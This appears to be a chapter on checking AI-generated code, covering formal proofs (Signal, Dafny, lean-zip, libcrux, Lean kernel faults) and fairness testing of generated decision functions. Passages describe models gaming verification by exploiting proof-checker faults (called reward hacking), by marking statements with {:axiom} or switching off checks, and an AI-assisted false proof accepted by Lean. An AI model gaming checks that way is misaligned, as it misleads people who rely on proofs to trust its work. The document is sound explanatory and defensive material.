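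The formal verification of Signal's protocol with Gemini reportedly produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the announcement gives a lower count of over three million (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*). The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. By either count, this part, which needs human judgement, is less than 1% of the whole. It is still a lot to read, and people need to check it carefully because an error in the definition of secrecy could make a valid proof worthless.

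Like the work on the 123 libraries, this project verified a harness. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the harness covers one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the proofs leave out, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and leaks through timing or power use. The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptographic operations are secure.

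The project found no new flaws in the code it covered. To test the method, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a Wired report that the flawed versions could not be verified, but that alone might only mean the agents failed to find a proof. VPNLab gives a more informative account, reporting that AlphaProof Code proved both versions insecure.

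### A search that must match a reference program

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) uses verification to decide whether to accept the result of a search, whereas the projects above verified code that people had already chosen. The researchers wanted faster code for the arithmetic on very large numbers that encryption requires, and they started from reference programs that an earlier system, Fiat Cryptography, had proved correct.

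1. The search translates the reference program into processor instructions.
2. It makes a random change, such as reordering two instructions or using a different instruction for the same operation.
3. It times both versions on a real processor and keeps the faster one.
4. After many rounds, an equivalence checker compares the result with the reference program and accepts or rejects it.

The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula in the inputs. It rewrites the formulas into a standard form, in which a + b and b + a look the same, and accepts the candidate if they match. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Rocq that whenever the checker accepts a candidate, the two programs give the same outputs. The checker may reject an equivalent program, but the only harm is that the final code may be slower. The task is manageable despite Turing's result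 because these programs have no loops or branches. The search produced the fastest known code for the arithmetic of two widely used encryption curves on recent Intel processors.

Selection in CryptOpt therefore guarantees only that the chosen program is equivalent to the reference, however many candidates the search tries. The program's measured speed can still depend partly on luck or on the particular processor. In Gallego's experiment, a suitable checker would have rejected the Monte Carlo kernel, which gave wrong results, but accepted the sumcheck kernel, which was only slow.

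The city could use this approach to speed up a housing function it already trusted, but not to find a better policy, because a list of past decisions isn't a reference program. If the reference contained the eight-bit counter, the checker would accept faster programs with the same fault and reject any candidate that corrected it.

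## How a program with a checked proof can still be wrong

The Dafny proof about waiting time was useful because of its postcondition. If an engineer deletes the postcondition and the loop invariant, Dafny accepts the version with the eight-bit counter. Dafny still proves that the loop stops for every allowed wait, but it proves nothing about how many points an applicant gets. A checked proof establishes only the statement that somebody chose to prove. It also depends on a trusted base, meaning the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for the proof to apply to the running program.

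### Proofs that establish very little

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the proofs of model-written programs establish. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula described in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and revises it until the verifier accepts it. A tool then translates the program into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises, and repeated this on two harder collections.

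| Problems | Programs that Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had no general statement about their output to prove. The 99.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that the system proved nearly every HumanEval program correct.

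The likely cause is the prompt, whose example program also lacked a postcondition. The example instead had a few test cases written as `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs were probably right, but the evidence for that is that 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests, not the proofs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people summarise such results, not the system that Li and colleagues built.

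The three percentages in each row correspond to three levels of checking. One of the paper's examples, a program that should return the largest number in a list, helps to explain them. Suppose that the program always returns 0. Without a postcondition, it reaches the first level, because Dafny accepts it. With the postcondition `result >= 0`, it reaches the second. This version reaches the third:

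```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The proof is valid, but it shows only that the result satisfies `MaxCorrect`, the specification used in the postcondition. `MaxCorrect` accepts any number that isn't negative, so the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. A proper specification would require the result to be in the list and no smaller than any other number there.

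Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. A postcondition that correctly defined a maximum inline would fail the third-level check, while one that referred to a definition that is always true would pass. The 1.9% therefore doesn't estimate how many proofs were meaningful.

The check is still useful as a filter, since it takes less than a hundredth of a second. Vempaty and colleagues built it into their system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the check. They then ran VCG on two sets of problems in Rust. Among programs whose components had all passed both the verifier and the check, 11.48% on one set (124 of 1,080) and 14.82% on the other (229 of 1,545) failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may have caused some of these failures, but so may errors in the translation to Rust, the code that runs the tests or the tests themselves.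 The experiment did not separate these causes.

Vempaty and colleagues checked the specifications more directly, using the 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and passed the hidden tests. They used Post2Exe, which tests whether a postcondition accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones, and compared the preconditions with the correct ones. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed every check. Some of the other 781 may have failed because Post2Exe can't translate every condition, but the result suggests that a right program often comes with a poor specification. A poor specification becomes dangerous when someone changes the program, because the verifier may then accept a faulty replacement.

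A strong postcondition isn't enough either if nobody has proved it. In Dafny, programmers can mark a statement with `{:axiom}`, which makes the verifier accept it without proof, or switch off verification for part of a program with `{:verify false}`. These features have legitimate uses, such as describing an outside library, but a model could also use them when it can't find a proof. The check in VCG doesn't detect proofs that rely on `{:axiom}`.

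### What 105 million runs found in a verified library

Even a proof of a strong statement covers only part of the software around it. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that for any data x smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a Claude agent searched lean-zip for faults in April 2026. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect invalid memory accesses and undefined operations. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory fault in the application code. That is a strong result for software that reads untrusted files, since older compression libraries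 have a long history of such faults. Much of it is probably due to the Lean language, whose rules prevent many memory errors, rather than to the theorem about compression.

The fuzzers found a way to crash lean-zip. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can contain a header that lists the size of its compressed data as several billion gigabytes. The part of lean-zip that reads archives tried to reserve that much memory and ran out. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the file. None of lean-zip's theorems covered the archive reader, so it had no specification to violate. The theorem about compression wouldn't have helped, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, and an attacker can put anything in a file.

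The agent also found a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program may then write far more than that into the space. This is the same kind of error as the one in the housing function's counter, but it lies in the trusted base. It affected every version of Lean up to then, and no proof about lean-zip could have exposed it, because the proofs assume that the runtime works.

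CompCert, the verified C compiler, is an earlier example of the same pattern. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it with randomly generated programs. According to kirancodes.me, they found faults in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps.

The housing function's proof assumes a wait of 0 to 1,200 months, which the city's web form has to calculate from a date. If the form passes days instead of months, someone who has waited three years appears to have waited 1,095 months. That is within the allowed range, so the proof still applies, but the applicant gets 91 points instead of 3.

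### The dispute over libcrux

Developers and critics may also disagree about which parts of a library are verified. In February 2026, such a dispute began over libcrux, a Rust encryption library from the company Cryspen. Another company, Symbolic Software, published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries.

A week later, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that only some of libcrux's modules were verified, that recently reported bugs were in unverified parts, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. One bug was in a wrapper, code through which other programs call the verified functions. Bhargavan had introduced another himself, in fallback code that never ran on his test machines.

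He also described nine years of experience with HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source, and another 1,800 lines of support code are unverified. Users most often found bugs in the unverified code. Twice, the developers found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs.

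Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported three errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. Two were in the specification, though the program itself gave the right answer in both cases. For example, decompressing a zero should give zero, but at one setting the specification gave 832. The third was a false lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) that numbers as large as 4,095 fit in a single bit.

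Checking the proofs properly should have exposed these errors, because a correct program can't satisfy a specification that requires a different answer. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's default build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while a status page listed the modules as fully verified.

The two companies' claims are partly compatible. Symbolic Software agrees that the program was right in the places where the specification was wrong, so those errors don't contradict Bhargavan's statement if "verified code" means the program alone. But a module is not verified if nobody has checked its proof. Excluding such modules would make Bhargavan's claim defensible, but it would then cover less code than the status page suggested. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, and the exchange was bitter, but the specifications and build settings are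 public, so other experts can check these points.

By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, listed thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal, and four were in specifications or proofs. This count supports Bhargavan's point that faults tend to occur outside the verified code, but it also shows that specifications and proofs need review. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified encryption library. The projects differed in how they handled these failures, for instance in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically.

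The libcrux proofs also depend on Hax, a tool that translates the Rust code into F\*, the language the proofs are written in. Bhargavan includes Hax among the tools users have to trust, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticises it for structural gaps.

### Faults in the proof checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that the proof was wrong, but Lean accepted it because of a fault in its kernel, the program that is supposed to reject every invalid proof. Nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently, also accepted it.

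A fault like this is serious because a contradiction implies every statement. Anyone who can get the kernel to accept one contradiction can use it to "prove" anything, including that the faulty housing function never penalises a longer wait.

According to the Lean team's account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and the team published a fix an hour later. The fault was in the kernel's code, not in the logic that the kernel implements. The version of nanoda that accepted the proof had an unrelated fault, which its developer had fixed about a week before, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

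A researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found another fault in the kernel, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records as fixed on 22 July. In August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) listed several more, some of which OpenAI had found with internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of the resulting false proofs. Two faults were beneath the kernel, one in the runtime's memory management and the other in an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers.

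Machine Logic notes that people have found such faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not only in Lean. Red Hat Bugzilla describes one in Rocq that the usual audit didn't catch. The command that lists a proof's assumptions reported none, even though the proof was unsound.

Faults in a proof checker matter more when a model writes the proofs. A person making an honest mistake is unlikely to write the exact construction that the checker's kernel wrongly accepts. But if a search rewards a model whenever the checker accepts a proof, the model can get the reward by exploiting a fault in the checker, which is a form of reward hacking.

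The usual defence is to keep the kernel small enough for experts to review and to run several checkers. Carneiro, who developed the checker lean4lean, writes that Lean was advertised from the start as having simpler foundations and multiple external checkers, partly in response to repeated news of faults in Rocq. The Collatz proof needed two separate faults to get past both Lean and nanoda, so the second checker made the attack harder. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) promises more investment in independent checkers.

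But separate checkers can share faults, as the separately written programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment did. Lean4lean also had the July fault because its developers had adapted the relevant part from the official kernel. Separate checkers reduce the risk most when their developers haven't copied one another's code or design.

Users now have many more checkers to choose from. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, had 36 entries, though some were variants of the same program. Eleven entries, including the official kernel, correctly classified all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs in the tests. A fixed set of tests can't show how a checker would handle a new kind of false proof, but it makes known faults harder to overlook.

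### From the checked code to the processor

For the housing function in Dafny, the trusted base would include at least the following:

| What the proof relies on | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The specification | It omits household size. |
| The code that calls the function | The web form passes days instead of months. |
| Dafny and its solver | A fault lets a false condition through. |
| The translation from Dafny to Python | The Python code behaves differently from the Dafny code. |
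| Python and its libraries | A memory error changes a stored number. |
| The operating system and processor | Another program on the machine reads applicants' details. |

The city should probably spend most of its effort on the first two rows, because nobody else uses its specification or its web form. Millions of other people use the same Python and processors, so there is a good chance that someone will find a fault that affects ordinary calculations.

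The lower layers are a much greater concern for encryption. Programmers try to write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, so that an attacker can't learn the key by timing the program. Bhargavan warns that a compiler may turn such code into branches whose timing depends on the key. The program still gives the right answers, so a proof of correctness remains valid even if the key leaks. Cryspen does not prove that libcrux's compiled code is free of such leaks.

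Even a proof about compiled instructions relies on a model of the processor, and the model can be wrong. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that became public in 2018. Processors save time by carrying out some instructions before determining whether the program needs them. If it doesn't, they discard the results, but this leaves traces that the attacks used to read secret data. Formal proofs offered no protection because their processor models did not include this behavior.

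### How to read a proof certificate

A proof certificate is a finished proof together with the statement it proves, in a form that a checker can examine. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, and recommends stricter checks for them than for honest work by people. These steps draw on its advice and on the failures above:

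1. Read the statement and every definition it uses before looking at the proof. Think of an obviously wrong program, such as one that always returns 0, and work out whether it would satisfy the statement.
2. Read the preconditions, and list the inputs and code that the proof doesn't cover. Test and review those parts separately.
3. List the assumptions. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` should report nothing beyond the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If it reports `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. In Dafny, search for `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}`.
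4. Run the checker again on a fresh copy, and confirm that the build settings don't skip any proofs. Do this in a sandbox, because building a Lean project can execute code from whoever wrote the proof.
5. Compare the statement with a copy that a trusted person wrote. Lean's `comparator` tool checks that the two match, including all their definitions. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs several independently written kernels. Update them all first, since an old copy of nanoda accepted the Collatz proof.
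6. Confirm that the deployed program comes from exactly the code in the proof, and record the compiler, runtime and processor it relies on. If any of these changes, find out whether the proof still applies.

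## Testing whether the code treats people differently by protected attribute

The simplest fairness requirement a specification can contain is that the program's output must not depend on a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Engineers can test this without knowing the correct output for any person.

### The attribute-change test

The test changes a person's protected attribute, holds every other input fixed and requires the same output. Let f be the program, n the person's other inputs, and p and p′ two values of the attribute. The program passes if, for every choice of these,

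f(n, p) = f(n, p′).

This is a metamorphic test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, applied it to programs written by language models.

The housing function doesn't take a protected attribute, so suppose that the city's form also passes it the applicant's sex, recorded as F, M or X. With the Hypothesis library, the test is:

```python
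@given(income=integers(0, 100_000), size=integers(1, 20),
       months=integers(0, 1200), postcode=sampled_from(POSTCODES))
def test_sex_changes_nothing(income, size, months, postcode):
    results = {priority(income, size, months, postcode, sex)
               for sex in ["F", "M", "X"]}
    assert len(results) == 1
```

A Python set keeps one copy of each distinct value, so `results` has a single member only if all three priorities are equal.

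Whether a test exposes bias also depends on the other inputs. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated function that decides whether someone would suit a career in journalism. It returns true if the person studied journalism and is not transgender. Changing the person's gender exposes the bias for a journalism graduate but not for a communication graduate, because the function rejects all communication graduates.

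An engineer can also search the code for the attribute. If a self-contained function never reads the applicant's sex, its output can't depend directly on sex, so no test is necessary.

### The Code Bias Score

Researchers use the attribute-change test to compare models. They have a model write many programs that make decisions about people, test each one and calculate the Code Bias Score:

Code Bias Score = 100 × (number of biased programs) / (number of programs that run).

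Rabbi and colleagues calculated this score with Solar, a tool that generates the tests, and SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 programming tasks. A typical task is to decide who qualifies for a benefit, a licence or a university award. The tests cover seven attributes: race, age, gender, religion, marital status, education and employment status. Each of four models wrote five programs per task, and the scores ranged from 28.34% for CodeLlama 70B to 60.58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

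The paper dates from May 2026, but its models date from 2023 and early 2024, so its scores are poor evidence about current models. *Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same range of scores.

The score also depends on which attributes count as protected. A program counts as biased if it fails for any of the seven attributes, which include education and employment status unless the task needs them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 34.64% of programs failed for education, 20.93% for gender and 19.42% for race. A reader who associates bias mainly with race and gender could easily misread the 60.58% score.

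A model's settings also affect its score. When Rabbi and colleagues made CodeLlama's token selection less random, its score rose from about 28% to 65%. The same change lowered the score of Google's codechat-bison from about 40% to 19%.

Other papers use the same name for different measures. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, call a function biased only if changing the attribute alters the result for enough people. They set the threshold at 10% to avoid penalising isolated cases. But with 50,000 applicants, changing the attribute could alter the result for 4,900 of them and the function would still count as unbiased. Before deciding whether to deploy the code, the city should investigate every difference.

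In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on functions that score job candidates, university applicants and patients. They found less bias on gender and race, which researchers have studied most, than on age or parents' income and education. For instance, most models favoured university applicants from high-income families.

Du and colleagues also asked the models to write test cases, and nine of the eleven did worse on fairness in this task than in writing functions. When a test needed a person at high risk of HIV, the models often made that person a Black man. An engineer who asks a model to invent housing applicants may therefore get a stereotyped set. The test above avoids this problem for sex by trying every value of that attribute on every applicant.

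Testing one program per task can also understate how often a model will produce biased code. In Huang and colleagues' study, 52.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's programs failed the test for age when it wrote one per task. When it wrote five per task, at least one program failed in 84.1% of the tasks, but all five failed in only 18.3%. An automated search generates far more than five programs, so its evaluator should reject any that fail the test.

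### Asking for fair code

Rabbi and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to think step by step and consider fairness. In the other, they gave it the persona of a fair and impartial developer. The table gives the resulting Code Bias Scores.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Step by step with fair persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58% | 72.65% | 68.66% |
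| codechat-bison | 40.06% | 55.51% | 49.10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 36.65% | 48.78% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34% | 25.72% | 25.13% |

Step-by-step prompts clearly increased bias in two of the four models, and the persona prompt increased it in three. Only CodeLlama became less biased, and the change was small. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out stereotypes the model has already learned, but they did not test this explanation.

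*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on FairCoder's scoring tasks, with and without reasoning. In contrast to earlier evidence, reasoning cut the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%. The share fell from 56% to 7% for Qwen3-32B but rose from 60% to 64% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

Some of this improvement may come from worse code. The three models whose bias fell most also had the largest drops in code quality, as measured by a tool that checks for errors and poor style. Sun and colleagues detected bias by reading the code for rules that add or subtract points by attribute, and they counted all generated programs, whether or not they ran, so a broken program with no such rule would count as unbiased. The Code Bias Score in Rabbi and colleagues' study leaves out programs that don't run.

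Naming the protected attributes seems to work better than a general appeal to fairness. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o which attribute was protected before asking it to choose inputs and write the function. The share of biased functions fell to zero for every attribute tested, though this result used the 10% threshold. Huang and colleagues named the attributes in a request to the older GPT-4, and its score fell only from 59.88% to 36.23%. When they also showed the model its failed test results and asked for corrections, the score fell to 10.48%.

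### A separate fairness reviewer

Rabbi and colleagues then built the Fairness Monitor Agent, which makes fairness the job of separate agents.

1. An analyst agent reads the task and sorts the inputs into required and restricted. Any input that the task doesn't clearly need is restricted.
2. A developer agent writes the program.
3. A reviewer agent looks for rules that use restricted inputs or leave out required ones, and reports them without editing the code.
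4. A repair agent rewrites the program. The review and repair steps run up to three times.

None of these agents has access to Solar's tests, so the final score is independent evidence. With GPT-3.5 Turbo in every role, the Code Bias Score fell from 48.40% for the developer agent alone to 16.91%, a 65.1% reduction. The programs also made better use of the inputs the tasks required.

The choice of baseline makes the reduction look larger. In another experiment in the same paper, a lone developer agent scored 35.95%. A team with separate agents for requirements, design and coding scored 20.78% without any fairness instructions, though only 74% of its programs ran. The gap between 20.78% and 16.91% could be due to chance, since each system wrote only one program per task. Much of the benefit may come from deciding which inputs are relevant before writing code.

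Most of the remaining bias involved employment status, which 16.62% of programs still used improperly after three rounds. Rabbi and colleagues think the reviewer accepted this use because employment is closely related to income. The reviewer and the developer were the same model, so the developer probably used employment status for the same reason.

### Programs that learn from past data

The programs discussed so far contain explicit rules, such as an if-statement that rejects transgender candidates. A machine-learning pipeline instead prepares data about past cases, trains a model on that data and uses the model to make predictions. Its code may mention race only in the list of inputs, and training then determines how race affects the predictions.

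Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, had ten models write machine-learning pipelines and programs made of if-statements for seven tasks, including credit scoring and predicting whether an offender will reoffend. On average, sensitive attributes appeared in 87.7% of the pipelines and 59.2% of the if-statement programs. The newest model tested was GPT-5 Mini.

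The models used the available inputs selectively. Bui and colleagues had included irrelevant attributes, such as a person's favourite colour, and Llama 3.3 70B used only 11.0% of these, compared with 89.1% of the sensitive attributes.

The number of available inputs also mattered, mainly for if-statement programs. When the number of non-sensitive inputs rose from 5 to 90, the share of Llama's if-statement programs that used sensitive attributes fell from 90% to 20%, while the share of its pipelines that did so fell only from 95% to 93%. A likely reason is that each extra input needs its own rule in an if-statement program, while a pipeline can take another column of data with almost no extra code.

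Bui and colleagues measured whether a program included an attribute, not whether it produced unequal outcomes. They didn't run the pipelines, and a trained model might give race little or no weight. The attribute-change test needs a trained model, so a tester would have to train the pipeline first. If the city's program retrained itself every month on new decisions, the city would have to repeat the test each time.

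### Legitimate uses of a protected attribute

Fairness through unawareness is the principle that a decision is fair if it doesn't use protected attributes. The attribute-change test checks for this kind of fairness, but in some tasks ignoring a protected attribute does harm. For example, a program that calculates a child's dose of medicine has to consider age, so a correct program would fail an attribute-change test for age.

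Developers may also need a protected attribute to find out whether a program works for everyone. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked agents to build programs that detect skin cancer in photographs. The training data included each patient's skin tone, but when the instructions didn't mention fairness, none of the programs built by an agent called AIDE read it. This satisfied fairness through unawareness, but it also left the programs with no way to check whether they missed more cancers on dark skin.

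When Richter and colleagues gave more detailed instructions that suggested specific methods, all seven AIDE pipelines measured performance by skin tone and tried to correct the differences. The corrections didn't make the pipelines fairer, and for the darkest skin the pipelines were often little better than chance at telling malignant images from benign ones. The agents used older OpenAI models, such as GPT-4.1.

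A rule may also use an attribute to correct past exclusion. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a function for admitting students to a teacher-training course adds a point if the applicant is male or belongs to an "underrepresented" race. The function fails the attribute-change test whatever the purpose of the extra point. Lawyers and the people responsible for admissions have to decide whether such a rule is lawful and desirable. The specification should therefore list the attributes a program is allowed to use and give a reason for each.

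### Combinations of attributes

Rabbi and colleagues say their test doesn't capture bias that appears when several attributes change together. This is a problem only if the tests don't vary the other inputs thoroughly enough. Suppose a function takes points away from women over 60. If the test for sex uses only applicants aged 40, and the test for age uses only men, the function passes both tests.

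Tests that change one attribute at a time can't miss bias against a combination of attributes, such as bias against older women, if they try every combination. If changing sex never alters the result at any age, and changing age never alters it for either sex, then changing both can't alter it either, because that is the same as changing one and then the other. The seven attributes in SocialBias-Bench have 50,000 combinations, which a computer can test quickly for a simple function. With more attributes, testers may have to sample, and could miss a rule that affects only a small group.

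### Changing one attribute may describe nobody

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a thought experiment about a pregnant woman whose job application is rejected. Changing only her recorded sex produces a record of a pregnant man, and it isn't clear what his treatment would reveal about hers. A program might also reject the record as invalid, and the test would then show a difference unrelated to unfairness.

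*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that changing someone's race while keeping their postcode may produce a record that matches few or no real people. Such a record can still expose a rule that uses race. But if the program passes, the city knows only that it doesn't use race directly. An applicant born into another group might also have had a different address and income, so the test doesn't show what priority they would have received.

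Counterfactual fairness is an attempt to answer that harder question. *Fairness in AI* (2024) explains that this method adjusts the person's other features to match the changed attribute before comparing results. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that deciding on those adjustments means choosing which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Two experts could make different choices and reach opposite verdicts on the same program.

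*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* matches each borrower with a real borrower from another group who has similar finances, which avoids inventing people. The city could match applicants of different races who have the same income, household size and waiting time. Matching them by postcode as well would hide any disadvantage that comes through postcode.

### A housing function that passes every test

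Suppose the search produces this function, where `NORTH` is the set of postcodes in the north of the city:

```python
def priority(income, size, months, postcode):
    points = max(0, 30 - income // 200)
    points += size + months // 12
    if postcode in NORTH:
        points += 10
    return min(points, 100)
```

The function never lowers anyone's priority for waiting longer or earning less. It also passes the attribute-change test for every protected attribute, including race, sex and religion, because it takes none of them as input.

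Now suppose that the city has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 belong to an ethnic minority.

| Group | Live in the north | Live in the south | Average points from postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 40 | 160 | 2.0 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 200 | 7.5 |

Minority applicants get 5.5 fewer points on average because of where they live. Each full year of waiting earns one point, so below the cap of 100, a family in the south has to wait ten years longer than an otherwise identical family in the north to reach the same priority. Homeless applicants without a postcode also do not get the ten points.

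The city could apply the attribute-change test to postcode, and the function would fail when the test compared a northern postcode with a southern one. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a similar approach, which examines the effect of changing proxies such as names, because a change of name is easier to define than a change of race. But testing proxies covers only those that someone has listed, and a function that used postcode for a good reason, such as allowing for high local rents, would also fail.

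Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a way to find proxies by measuring how strongly an input's values indicate membership of a group. For the south, the calculation compares the share of minority applicants who live there with the share of everyone else:

(160/200) / (200/800) = 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2.

This ratio is a Bayes factor. Learning that an applicant lives in the south multiplies by 3.2 the odds that they belong to the minority, which raises the probability from 20% to about 44%.

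Sharma recommends setting a threshold for the Bayes factor rather than the final probability. A 95% probability of membership requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so proxies for small groups would usually go undetected. The organisation has to choose the threshold, and here a lenient one would miss a postcode rule that counts as much as ten years of waiting. Very small areas are also a problem, because a postcode with only one applicant always appears to identify that person's group perfectly.

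This method examines one input at a time, so it can miss combinations of inputs. Postcode and surname, for example, might each be weak evidence of someone's race but strong evidence together. The method also needs data on group membership, which many organisations don't collect. Lenders often estimate group membership from surnames and addresses, and Sharma shows how to adjust the threshold for the resulting error.

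Removing every proxy is rarely practical. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that an input can carry information about a protected group and also be relevant to the decision, so removing it can make decisions less accurate. The city could replace postcode with each applicant's actual rent, which is closer to what it wants to know. But if the evaluator still rewards agreement with officers who neglected the south, the search may reproduce some of that neglect through rent, income or household size where these differ between districts.

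## Auditing outcomes across groups

In an outcome audit, auditors run the program on real cases and compare the results for different groups, whatever inputs the program uses. This can reveal disparities that attribute-change tests miss. The housing function that adds ten points for a northern postcode passes every attribute-change test, yet it gives minority applicants 5.5 fewer points on average.

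### The steps of an audit

1. Choose the decision and the groups. The function returns a priority, but a family cares about whether it gets aid. The city should therefore compare who ends up above the cutoff that its budget allows.
2. Obtain representative cases, with each person's protected attributes. Last year's full list of applicants is better than the selection set, since the search may have fitted the function to that set. The city can keep race and sex in a separate file that the function never reads.
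3. Run the finished program on these cases, with the same data preparation and cutoff that the city will use.
4. Compute the rates for each group.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in those rates, because a gap between small groups may be due to chance.
6. Investigate the cause of any gap. Engineers can remove one rule at a time and rerun the function. If they remove the postcode rule and a gap remains, it must come from income, household size or waiting time. Someone then has to judge whether the rule responsible has a good enough reason.

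### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose that the city has a reliable way to establish which applicants really need aid. It could then ask for any of three kinds of equality:

- **Equal selection rates:** the same share of each group gets aid. Researchers also call this statistical parity or demographic parity.
- **Equal error rates:** among families in need, the same share of each group gets aid (the true-positive rate), and among families not in need, the same share of each group gets it anyway (the false-positive rate).
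- **Equal predictive value:** among families that get aid, the same share of each group is in need.

All three sound reasonable, but they can conflict. For example, a function could have the same error rates in two groups of 1,000 applicants, where 50% of one group and 20% of the other are in need.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families in need | 500 | 200 |
| In need and get aid | 400 | 160 |
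| Not in need but get aid | 100 | 160 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 50% |

A decision to give aid is right 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, even though the function is no less accurate for group B. A larger share of group B's families don't need aid, so a 20% false-positive rate produces more mistaken decisions to give it.

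The city would have to cut mistaken awards in group B from 160 to 40 to raise the predictive value there to 80% while still reaching the same 160 families in need. The false-positive rate in group B would then be 5%, so a family that doesn't need aid would be four times as likely to get it in group A as in group B. If the city instead selected 50% of families in each group, it would have to help 500 families in group B, where only 200 are in need, so the predictive value there could be no higher than 40%.

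### The incompatibility theorems

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group that is in need, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true-positive rate, false-positive rate and predictive value. Counting the four kinds of outcome gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

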